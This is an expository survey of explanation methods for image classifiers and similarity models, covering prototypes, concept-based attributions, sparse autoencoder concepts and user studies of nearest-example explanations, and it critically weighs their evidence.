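Computing these explanations can be manageable in practice even when the problem is hard. The researchers used specialised solvers and a single neighbour to compute explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and about a thousand training examples. In one example, a classifier recognised a handwritten 4 in a black-and-white image of 784 pixels. Changing 13 pixels was enough to make the classifier label it a 9, and these pixels corresponded to a visible difference between the two digits.

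This works well for digits because a few pixels can complete a stroke that people recognise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, far more than in these experiments. A list of decisive pixels also wouldn't distinguish colour from texture. Applying the method to embeddings would shorten the list, but the answer is readable only if the features already have names, and the positions of an embedding don't. Editing an embedding along directions with known meanings is one way to supply them.

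### Sufficient reasons made of prototypes

Soria and colleagues apply the idea of a sufficient reason to part-prototype models, using matches in place of pixels, and found that a ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches seldom guarantee its result. They also tried to shorten the explanations by using known distances to limit unknown ones. If a patch is 1 unit from a pelican prototype, which is 5 units from a swan prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the swan prototype. The explanation can then leave out the swan distance unless the exact value matters.

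For simple images this sometimes gave shorter explanations, but for birds it required thousands of distances between patches and prototypes. When the model misclassified a bird, the explanation had to include all 98,000 distances.

In later work, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other models and compared how many of the strongest matches it takes to guarantee a bird's class. The average was 314 for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's weights are never negative and most are zero, which leaves few other matches that could change the result. A reader could look through 18 prototypes, though PIP-Net's number varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38.

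Such a list guarantees the predicted class but doesn't explain any of its matches. Given how much accuracy PIP-Net lost when the hue changed, several of the 18 may depend on colour. The reader would still have to edit the photograph to find out which.

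## Naming the shared property with concepts

A high hue value for the pelican match shows that colour mattered, but a person still has to look at the picture to see that the colour was orange. Concept-based methods try to identify the property itself, such as orange, stripes or a long beak. Some choose from a list that people wrote in advance, so each concept already has a name. Others extract concepts from the model's embeddings, which requires no list but leaves the concepts unnamed.

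### Choosing a word from a list

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, describe a ring and a necklace that a model rated as a good match. A heat map on the necklace would be correct but uninformative, because the picture contains nothing else. Their method, SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation), adds the word "golden". It works in three steps:

1. Hide random parts of one image and record how the similarity score changes, which gives a heat map.
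2. Use a separate network, trained on labelled images, to estimate which attributes the image has and where.
3. Rank the attributes by a weighted sum of three numbers: how likely the attribute is, how well its location matches the heat map, and how much it influences the similarity model in general.

The last number comes from an earlier method, TCAV. It trains a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images that have an attribute, such as stripes, from those of images that don't. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept direction for stripes. TCAV then measures how often a small step in that direction has a positive effect on the model's predictions. This gives one ranking of attributes for the whole model, regardless of which two images the user is comparing.

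Plummer and colleagues tested SANE on fashion products with 205 possible attributes and on animals with 85 attributes. If the chosen attribute matters, removing it should lower the similarity score. Most attributes are harder to replace in a photograph than colour, so the researchers substituted other photographs that lacked the chosen attribute but were nearly the same in their other attributes.

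| How the attribute was chosen | Change in score, fashion | Change in score, animals |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −6.3% | −8.5% |
| TCAV alone | −8.5% | −22.0% |
| SANE without TCAV | −10.9% | −10.7% |
| Full SANE | −11.8% | −24.1% |

The full method did best on both collections. But on animals, TCAV alone did nearly as well, so most of the effect there came from a ranking that doesn't depend on the pair being compared. An attribute can be important to a model in general without being the reason two particular animals match.

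In a user study, 59 people guessed which of two images the model had rated as the better match for a third.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, fashion | Correct guesses, animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Heat maps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| SANE's attribute | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Heat maps and SANE's attribute | 70.0% | 52.5% |

On the fashion images, people with heat maps did worse than people with no explanation, yet all of them called the maps helpful. People did better with SANE's attribute than with heat maps on both collections. But only about eight people took part in each of the study's seven versions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

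### Examples generated to show a concept

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also uses nearest examples, but they are artificial images, each generated to show a named concept. For five species of wild bee, an entomologist suggested three concepts: fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated pictures of each. CoProNN computes the classifier's embeddings for these pictures and for a set of random images, then finds the ten nearest to a new photograph. If six of them are fuzzy orange bees, that concept scores 0.6. The user reads that the bee belongs to a certain species because some concepts are present and others absent.

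The researchers compared these scores with the concepts that apply to each species. CoProNN's scores were closer, by cosine similarity, than those of two rival methods for four of the five bees. For the two species that need two concepts, it usually found only one. Finding one correct concept and nothing else would give a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and CoProNN averaged 0.78 and 0.76 on those species.

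This test measures whether the concepts describe the bee, not whether the classifier used them. A photograph may be close to the pictures of fuzzy orange bees because of the orange, the bee's pose, or the flower under it. The prompt specifies what the pictures should show, but their closeness to the photograph is another similarity score that doesn't explain why the images are alike.

In a user study, 75 of the 80 participants met the minimum standard for inclusion. Each identified ten bees with the help of the classifier's suggestions, two of which were wrong. People who also saw CoProNN's explanations got 8.24 right on average, compared with 8.05 for the others, and accepted 23.5 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 29.3 percent. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot mistakes, but the evidence for this is weak. The averages and standard deviations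 for correct answers imply a *p*-value of about 0.6.

SANE and CoProNN can only give reasons from their lists. If a classifier recognised a bee by traces of file compression, CoProNN would still describe the bee as orange, yellow or brown, or report that no concept was present. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that an insufficient set of concepts leads to inaccurate or useless explanations.

### Learning concepts from the embeddings

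Roberts and colleagues avoid the list by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an embedding into a vector of mostly zeros and then rebuilds the embedding from that vector. The vector is usually much longer than the embedding. Each entry has its own concept direction in latent space, and its value, called the concept's activation, determines how much of that direction to add when rebuilding the embedding. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few nonzero activations, in the hope that each direction will represent a single property.

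Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of two images, *vₖ* the direction of concept *k*, and *uₖ* and *wₖ* its activations in the two images. The autoencoder approximates *a* as Σₖ *uₖvₖ* and *b* as Σₖ *wₖvₖ*. To find out how much a concept matters to the similarity *f*(*a*, *b*), the method removes it from one image at a time and adds up the two drops in the score:

*eₖ* = [*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a* − *uₖvₖ*, *b*)] + [*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *b* − *wₖvₖ*)].

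*f* can be any similarity measure. If it is the dot product, the first bracket equals *uₖvₖ* · *b*. When the autoencoder rebuilds *a* exactly, these terms add up to *a* · *b* over all concepts, and so do the terms from the second bracket. The contributions therefore add up to twice the similarity score.

Suppose there are two concept directions, orange at (1, 0) and long beak at (0, 1), and two pelicans with the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their similarity score, the dot product, is 7. Removing orange from either pelican lowers the score by 6, and adding the two drops gives orange a contribution of 12. Removing the long beak from either one lowers the score by 1, so the beak contributes 2. The contributions total 14, twice the score. These pelicans therefore match mainly because of their colour. The same calculation would distinguish the two training images that both scored 8/9 for different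 reasons.

With cosine similarity, the contributions no longer add up to exactly twice the similarity, because removing a concept also changes the length of the embedding. In this example they would add up to about 1.35 instead of 1.98.

Learned directions are rarely all at right angles, and they can't be if there are more of them than numbers in the embedding. This makes the contributions harder to read. If the long-beak direction moves to (0.6, 0.8), a first bird with an activation of 2 for orange and 1 for long beak has the embedding (2.6, 0.8). A second bird with no orange and an activation of 2 for long beak has the embedding (1.2, 1.6). Their dot product is 4.4. The beak contributes 2 and orange contributes 2.4, even though only one of the birds is orange. A high contribution therefore doesn't guarantee that both images have the property.

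The total also doesn't show that the concepts mean anything, because it would be just as correct for randomly chosen directions that could rebuild the embeddings.

### Tests on collages

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on six vision networks, using collages of four small photographs, each showing a different kind of object, such as a car, a bird or a truck. They knew which objects any two collages shared, and they limited the autoencoder to ten concepts, one for each kind of object.

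In one test, researchers swapped the corresponding concepts in the embeddings of two collages with different objects. If the concepts captured the objects, the similarity between the collages should have stayed the same. The median change in cosine similarity was at most 10 percent. In another test, they removed a shared concept from one collage in each pair, which lowered the cosine similarity in 91 to 95 percent of pairs.

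They also compared removing a concept from the embedding with hiding the object in the image, such as by blurring it or painting it black. For all six networks, removing the concept left the embedding closer to those of real collages than hiding the object did. This is an advantage because pixel edits can produce images unlike any in the network's training data, which makes its response hard to interpret.

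The concept directions overlapped in one pair of collages. The first collage contained a truck, and the second contained a car but no truck. Removing the truck concept from the first still made the two less similar, presumably because trucks and cars share wheels and windows. Roberts and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit of ten concepts, since a longer list might include a separate concept for wheels, but they expect similar overlaps in ordinary use.

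### Recovering the score

Another test measured how well the contributions predict the similarity score. The researchers computed the contributions of 1,500 concepts for each of 3,000 pairs of images. They fitted a linear formula to 80 percent of the pairs and used it to predict the scores of the rest. The table gives *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

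| Method | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing concepts from the embedding | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CSIM: multiplying the two images' activations | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Adding the two images' gradients | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Blurring concepts in the image | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The figures for CSIM, an earlier method from the same group, match its results with 500 concepts. With 1,000 or more, CSIM's predictions failed completely. The new method also did better than CSIM when both used 500 concepts, reaching 0.96 for cosine similarity. But the new method failed too at 2,000 concepts, with an *R*² of −14.8, while blurring still reached 0.66. A likely reason is that the formula then had to learn 2,000 weights from only 2,400 pairs.

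A high *R*² is less impressive than it may seem, because the method calculates the contributions from changes in the same score that the formula predicts. If the score is a dot product and the rebuilding is exact, adding up the contributions and halving the total gives exactly that score. The test shows that little information is lost, but not that the concept with the largest contribution actually represents stripes.

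### Striped shirts

The main example compares a striped shirt with a striped blouse. Roberts and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,500 concepts on a general-purpose network's embeddings of clothing photographs. Concept 1184 contributed most to the similarity. They show the four patches that activate it most, all striped, and a heat map that follows the stripes on the shirt, so they call it the stripe concept. The next-largest contributors seem to stand for the neckline, shirt patterns and curves.

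Another of the top five, number 1245, seems to reflect the contrast between the garment and the background. Someone searching for similar clothes wouldn't want this to count. A developer who sees it in the list could remove its contribution from the score or choose training data that makes the network rely on it less. A heat map might have shown that the edges of the garment mattered, but it wouldn't have given the developer a direction to remove.

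The contributions can also be used to search for pairs that are alike for the same reason. The method treats a pair's 1,500 contributions as a vector and ranks other pairs by the dot product of their vectors with that one. For a pair of striped shirts, it found more striped shirts, while a search for pairs with nearly the same cosine similarity returned plain ones. In three other examples, it matched dark colours, necklines and sleeves. The search directly addresses the problem that pairs can have the same score for different reasons, but four chosen examples don't show how often it succeeds.

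### The question returns

Number 1184 has no name until someone looks at its four patches and decides they show stripes. But the patches may also share a fabric, a contrast between light and dark, or a set of parallel edges. The reader who asked how the shirt and the blouse were alike now has to ask the same question about the four patches.

In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), the images that most activate one feature of a sparse autoencoder share both a white throat and black eyes, so a reader can't tell from them which of the two the feature responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recommends showing patches instead of whole images, because some features respond to a single small patch and the rest of the image is then a distraction. This can help, but a patch that contains only a throat still has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the feature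 could be responding to any of them.

It may be easier to see what a concept's example patches have in common than what two similar images have in common. A single similarity score combines everything the two images share, whereas an autoencoder separates it into parts and shows different patches for each. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that the top images for the network's ordinary units mix several things, while those for autoencoder features show single attributes, such as blond hair. If every concept were that simple, a few patches would usually be enough to identify it. Researchers have measured how well people can work out what a unit responds to from its top images.

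### Can people tell what a unit responds to?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a unit of an image classifier and nine that activated it least. Participants then picked which of two new photographs strongly activated the unit, and were right 92 percent of the time. Accuracy was 82 percent with artificial images optimised to activate the unit, and close to the 50 percent expected from guessing with no examples. In a second experiment, accuracy was 73 percent with a single strongly activating photograph, so additional examples helped considerably.

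These were the easiest possible choices, because one of the new photographs was always among the strongest for the unit and the other among the weakest. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the experiment with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was around 80 percent, and larger or newer networks were no easier to understand. For two of the networks, the researchers also used slightly less extreme test images, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with artificial images. Two shirts that someone wants to compare will seldom be among the strongest examples of any concept, so people may understand a concept's top patches and still misjudge its role in an ordinary pair.

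Overall resemblance may also be enough to pick the right photograph, as in the ProtoConcepts study. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that is harder to solve by resemblance alone. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and had to say which copy activated the unit more. They were right 60 percent of the time without examples and 66 to 68 percent with them, depending on the type of example. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have given 63 percent. Examples therefore added little to what people could guess from the photograph. Even the two lead researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants.

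All three studies tested ordinary units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Concepts from a sparse autoencoder might be easier to name, but the evidence is mixed. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model written descriptions of patches from five images that strongly activated a concept, along with the activations. The model guessed the concept and then predicted the activations in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection, although every autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings well. The low correlations may be partly due to the descriptions, which leave out visual detail. In a small survey, people recognised one concept as branches and another as water, but their predictions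 of where the concepts would be active varied widely.

### An illusion of meaning

People may also see a clear pattern that is wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined a language model, using sentences instead of images. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia articles, they described events on particular dates, and in novels, people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have been confident about what the unit stood for.

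The units showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as the units. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, 80 percent of those for units, and 14 percent of sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model grouping similar sentences together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to lie close to each other, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it.

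The same could happen with images, since training also places similar photographs near one another. Four striped patches are therefore weaker evidence for a stripe concept than they appear, especially if every photograph in the collection shows a person wearing a top. Number 1184 might be most active for something else in photographs of animals or buildings. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking interpretations on several collections, but Roberts and colleagues did not report doing this for the stripe concept.

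### Testing a concept by changing the image

One reply is that the top patches only have to suggest a meaning, which an experiment can then test. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats learned features as hypotheses for controlled experiments. This would stop the regress, because the evidence for the name "stripes" would come from an experiment instead of more pictures that look alike.

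Removing number 1184 from an embedding shows that the similarity score depends on that direction, but not that the direction represents stripes. To test that, one would have to remove the stripes from the shirt without changing its cut or fabric and see whether the activation drops, then add stripes to other things and see whether it rises.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built two collections of artificial image pairs for such tests, one based on the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011. The two images in each pair differ in exactly one attribute. Only their own measure of interpretability, among those they examined, reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They also found that using more concepts can make the concepts match the attributes less well. Roberts and colleagues chose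 1,500 concepts because removing concepts disturbed the embeddings least at that number, but it may not give the clearest concepts.

Another option is to make the concept visible. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes reconstructions of an image with one feature strengthened or suppressed. If suppressing a feature makes only the stripes fade, the reader no longer has to guess what several patches have in common. Roberts and colleagues can't yet show how an image would look with a concept removed, and they suggest using an image generator to do so.

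Testing a concept has the same drawbacks as testing a match, because someone has to suspect the right property and the edits have side effects. But it takes less work, because a name that passes the tests applies to every pair of images in which the concept is active.

### Open problems with learned concepts

Roberts and colleagues list several limits of their method. It assumes that an embedding is a weighted sum of concept directions, which other researchers have questioned. It may also miss abstract or relational similarities. The concepts depend on the images used to train the autoencoder and may differ between training runs, and the best number of concepts is hard to determine.

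They also leave user studies to future work, so nobody has tested whether their explanations help people understand why two images are similar. A study could adapt Plummer and colleagues' guessing game by showing participants the striped shirt, the blouse and the five leading concepts, then asking them to predict whether the score would fall further if the shirt lost its stripes or its neckline.

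## What similar examples are good for without a stated reason

Someone can check whether a bird in a photograph is a pelican by comparing it with a few pictures of pelicans, without knowing why the model labelled it one. Defenders of similar examples can therefore accept that these explanations don't identify the feature the images share, because many users have other goals. They may want to catch a mistake, clean up the training data, apply knowledge they can't put into words, or decide how far to trust the model.

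### Spotting a wrong prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the input. Before each question, all participants read a short definition of the label and saw three random images of the class. Any benefit from the nearest examples was therefore in addition to the benefit of knowing roughly what the class looked like.

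A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third contained adversarial noise that made the classifier make mistakes. The table shows how often participants judged the labels correctly.

| Extra help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
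| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the examples often helped because they did not look like the input. In one case, the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, and the nearest lorikeet examples had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. A user who notices this can reject the label without knowing which similarities the model relied on.

The examples did harm on dog breeds because most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart. When noise made the classifier confuse two breeds, the examples tended to lead people to accept the wrong label. Results were better for ordinary photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the noisy images and weighted the rest to match the original collection, people with nearest examples judged 82.9 percent of the dog labels correctly, compared with 81.1 percent for a simple rule that accepts any label above a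 certain confidence. People with heat maps, or with no extra help, did worse than the rule.

The researchers also tested 11 machine learning experts on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the five who saw heat maps. This is weak evidence because the groups were so small, and the *p*-value calculated from the averages and standard deviations is about 0.09.

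Similar examples can also make mistakes look reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, in which similar examples made participants see a classifier's errors as more correct. Users who see how an error could have happened may excuse it.

### Finding faults in the training data

A developer may be more interested in the example than in the input, because the example can expose a labelling mistake. Suppose a model labels a pelican a swan, and the nearest example is another pelican that somebody mislabelled as a swan. The developer can see the wrong label without knowing whether the two birds matched by colour or shape.

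It is harder to tell whether the wrong label caused the wrong prediction. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible to check by using a nearest-neighbour classifier to make the prediction from the network's embeddings. The prediction is the sum of the training examples' labels, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose swans are labelled 1 and pelicans 0. If three neighbours have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and labels of 1, 0 and 0, the prediction is 0.6, so the predicted class is swan. If the first label is a mistake, correcting it lowers the prediction to 0, and the predicted class becomes pelican.

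Dong and colleagues found that a few examples could account for a prediction in this way with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network, although accuracy depended heavily on which layer supplied the embeddings. The calculation treats the embeddings as fixed, but the network may have learned them from the same faulty labels, so retraining it on corrected labels could change which neighbours it finds.

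Influence functions are another option, and they don't rely on similarity. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes Koh and Liang's method, which estimates how changing a training example would change the model's parameters and, in turn, the error on a given input. The most influential example may look nothing like the input, but a developer can still check the example's label.

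Bias is harder to find than a wrong label because it may not be visible in any single example. For *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 such people about mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. One participant said that if a diabetes model's typical patient differed a lot from them, they would question whether the model worked for their group. Most participants missed this use because they thought typical examples were just similar ones. Even an attentive user would have learned nothing from the bird photographs in which the model relied on file compression.

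### Knowledge without words

Similar examples suit experts because experts often reason from past cases. Poché and colleagues describe the usual cycle of case-based reasoning, an approach popular in medicine: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit the new problem, and retain the result for later. A model that shows a similar example only retrieves the case, but the doctor can then revise the solution. The doctor may also notice an important difference between two scans without being able to name it, as with the unnamed type of breast tissue mentioned earlier.

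*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). It shows the input's nearest neighbours, individually and in summary, and lets the user edit the input to see how the output changes. A cardiologist who suspects that one part of the curve matters can alter that part and see the result without having to name it.

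All this depends on what the user already knows. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds. One worried that examples wouldn't help a novice identify the bird more accurately when two species differ only subtly. The results for dog breeds support this worry.

### What people prefer

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 choices from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and participants picked the better explanation. When a similar example was one of the options, they chose it 89.6 percent of the time for images, 70.9 percent for audio and 84.8 percent for electrocardiograms. The second most preferred explanation for images, a heat map, was chosen in 50.8 percent of its comparisons.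 But for text, participants chose similar examples only 43.7 percent of the time, perhaps because the nearest training texts could seem unrelated to the input, and chose a method that highlights words 70.4 percent of the time.

Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that these figures measure what appeals to people without technical knowledge, not which method is better. They suggest that a heat map might highlight the sky to explain why a model recognised an aeroplane, when people would rather see the aeroplane highlighted. This should worry anyone who relies on the result, because if the model did use the sky, people rejected the more informative explanation for showing that. The examples for audio and electrocardiograms often matched the input down to the background noise. Participants may have found this impressive, but it could also mean that the model was using the noise.

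In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed examples to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a site where a model guesses what people are drawing. When the model failed, some users saw normative examples, which show how other people drew the intended object. These users felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples, which show similar drawings of other things, didn't always improve users' opinion of the system. This is possibly because they sometimes exposed the model's limitations, which may make an explanation more useful even if users like it less.

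The Merlin users were less enthusiastic about examples. Kim and colleagues showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of them wrong. Everyone found the examples easy to understand, and four thought they would help them decide when to trust the app. But eight called them uninformative, and one said that an example "kind of tells you nothing" because it doesn't show which features the app used. Another thought examples would be "cheating" unless the app worked by grouping similar photos. Fourteen of the 20 users named prototypes of parts, such as a wing or a beak, among their favourite explanations.

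These results are consistent with those of Jeyakumar and colleagues, who offered no prototypes or named concepts as alternatives. People may prefer a similar example to a heat map and still prefer matched parts to both. Merlin already shows good photographs of each species, so another photograph added little. Kim and colleagues recommend marking the matched parts and adding a short description, such as white stripes across the folded wing. Similarity criteria that mean nothing to users are also listed as a common pitfall in Microsoft's design guidance.

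### Trust and prediction

Participants in Jin and colleagues' study used similar examples mainly to check decisions and build trust. They compared the cases and worked out for themselves how the model might have reached its decision. Some were confused when similar examples had different predictions, and some wanted the shared features highlighted in a table.

One participant, aged 33, doubted that they would ever get diabetes until they read about a similar person who had it, which made the prediction convincing "on an emotional level". But the example came from a mock-up card filled in by hand, not from a model. It would have been just as convincing if the model had been useless, so we can't tell from this kind of trust whether a model deserves it.

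*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which people trusted explanations by rules more than explanations by examples when they made actual decisions, but less in proxy tasks, which are simplified substitutes for such decisions. A stricter test is whether people can predict the model's behaviour. According to notes on another study, *Evaluating XAI*, rules helped participants identify the factor behind a system's advice better than examples did, but neither kind of explanation taught them to predict what the system would do. Stating the reason for one decision may therefore not be enough to make the next one predictable.

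### An analogy or a keyword

If naming the feature always helped, people who saw the relevant words should predict a model better than people who saw only other cases. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, compared the two for a model that rates how far apart two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. One method listed the words that contributed most to the distance. Another showed analogies, which are other pairs of sentences that stand in a similar relation to each other. It chooses pairs *zᵢ* for an input pair *x* by minimising

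Σᵢ (δ(*zᵢ*) − δ(*x*))² + λ₁ Σᵢ *G*(*zᵢ*, *x*) − λ₂ Σᵢ Σⱼ *D*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)²,

where δ is the model's distance between the two sentences of a pair. The first term favours pairs with nearly the same distance as the input pair. *G* is small if going from the first sentence to the second changes the embedding in the same direction in both pairs. *D* measures how much the chosen pairs differ from one another, so the last term rewards variety. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

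In one example, the two input sentences differed only in whether a man was playing a harp or a keyboard, and the model put them at a distance of 0.38. The closest analogy paired a man playing hackysack with a man playing a keyboard, at a distance of 0.40. Varied examples, like varied patches of a prototype, are meant to rule out irrelevant features, such as patients' social backgrounds when a model compares their diseases.

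The study had 41 participants, most with a background in data science, engineering or business analytics. They predicted whether the model would call each pair similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Analogies and keywords both worked significantly better than three simpler methods. Analogies did slightly better than keywords, but not significantly. In their comments, some participants found the analogies more informative or reliable, others preferred the keywords because they were short and precise, and a few wanted both.

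Naming the feature therefore gave no clear advantage here, but this may have little to do with understanding. Participants saw the model's distance for each analogy, and the method chooses analogies whose distances are close to the input pair's, so participants could often have answered correctly by copying the number. The keywords also came with an estimate of the distance. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues present other evidence that people used their own judgement with the analogies, but a group that saw only the numbers would have been a better test. Sentences also differ from photographs because a reader can usually say what changed between two sentences.

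### What a nearest example claims

Another defence is that a nearest example never claimed to identify a shared feature. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define a more modest claim, called consistency: inputs that get the same explanation should also get the same prediction. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for an input *x* and *e*(*x*) its explanation, the consistency at *x* is

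*m*(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) ),

where *x*′ is another input drawn at random from those the model will meet in practice. Suppose ten equally common photographs all have the same training image as their nearest example, and the model labels nine of them pelican and one swan. Consistency is 0.9 for each of the nine and 0.1 for the other, which averages 0.82. Someone who saw only the example and always guessed "pelican" would be right nine times out of ten.

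This claim can be true even if nobody can find a feature that the images share. It can also be trivially true. Nguyen and colleagues took their examples only from the predicted class, so two inputs with the same example always had the same prediction, whatever the network had relied on.

Dasgupta and colleagues add a second requirement, sufficiency, which says that any other input an explanation applies to should get the same prediction, even if the method would explain that input differently. This depends on when an example counts as applying to an input. If it applies only to inputs that have it as their nearest example, sufficiency and consistency are the same. But a user who sees one pelican can't tell whether it is also the nearest example for a new photograph, because another training image might be closer. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a person can hardly check this without the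 whole set of examples. For CUB-200-2011, the user would need thousands of photographs and also the model's distances, since the image that looks closest may not be the closest in latent space.

Alternatively, an example could apply to every input within a fixed distance of it. This rule is easier to check because it doesn't involve the other examples, though it still requires the model's distance measure. It also allows two examples to apply to one input. With a limit of 1, a photograph at a distance of 0.8 from a pelican example and 0.5 from a swan example falls under both. If the model labels the photograph a swan, that counts against the pelican example's sufficiency, although the user would have seen only the swan example.

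Developers could estimate consistency from a large sample of inputs, but only if the same explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that faithfulness can't be verified without this repetition. CUB-200-2011 has fewer test photographs than training photographs, so many of the possible nearest examples would never appear twice. A model that chose from a few hundred stored examples would be much easier to test.
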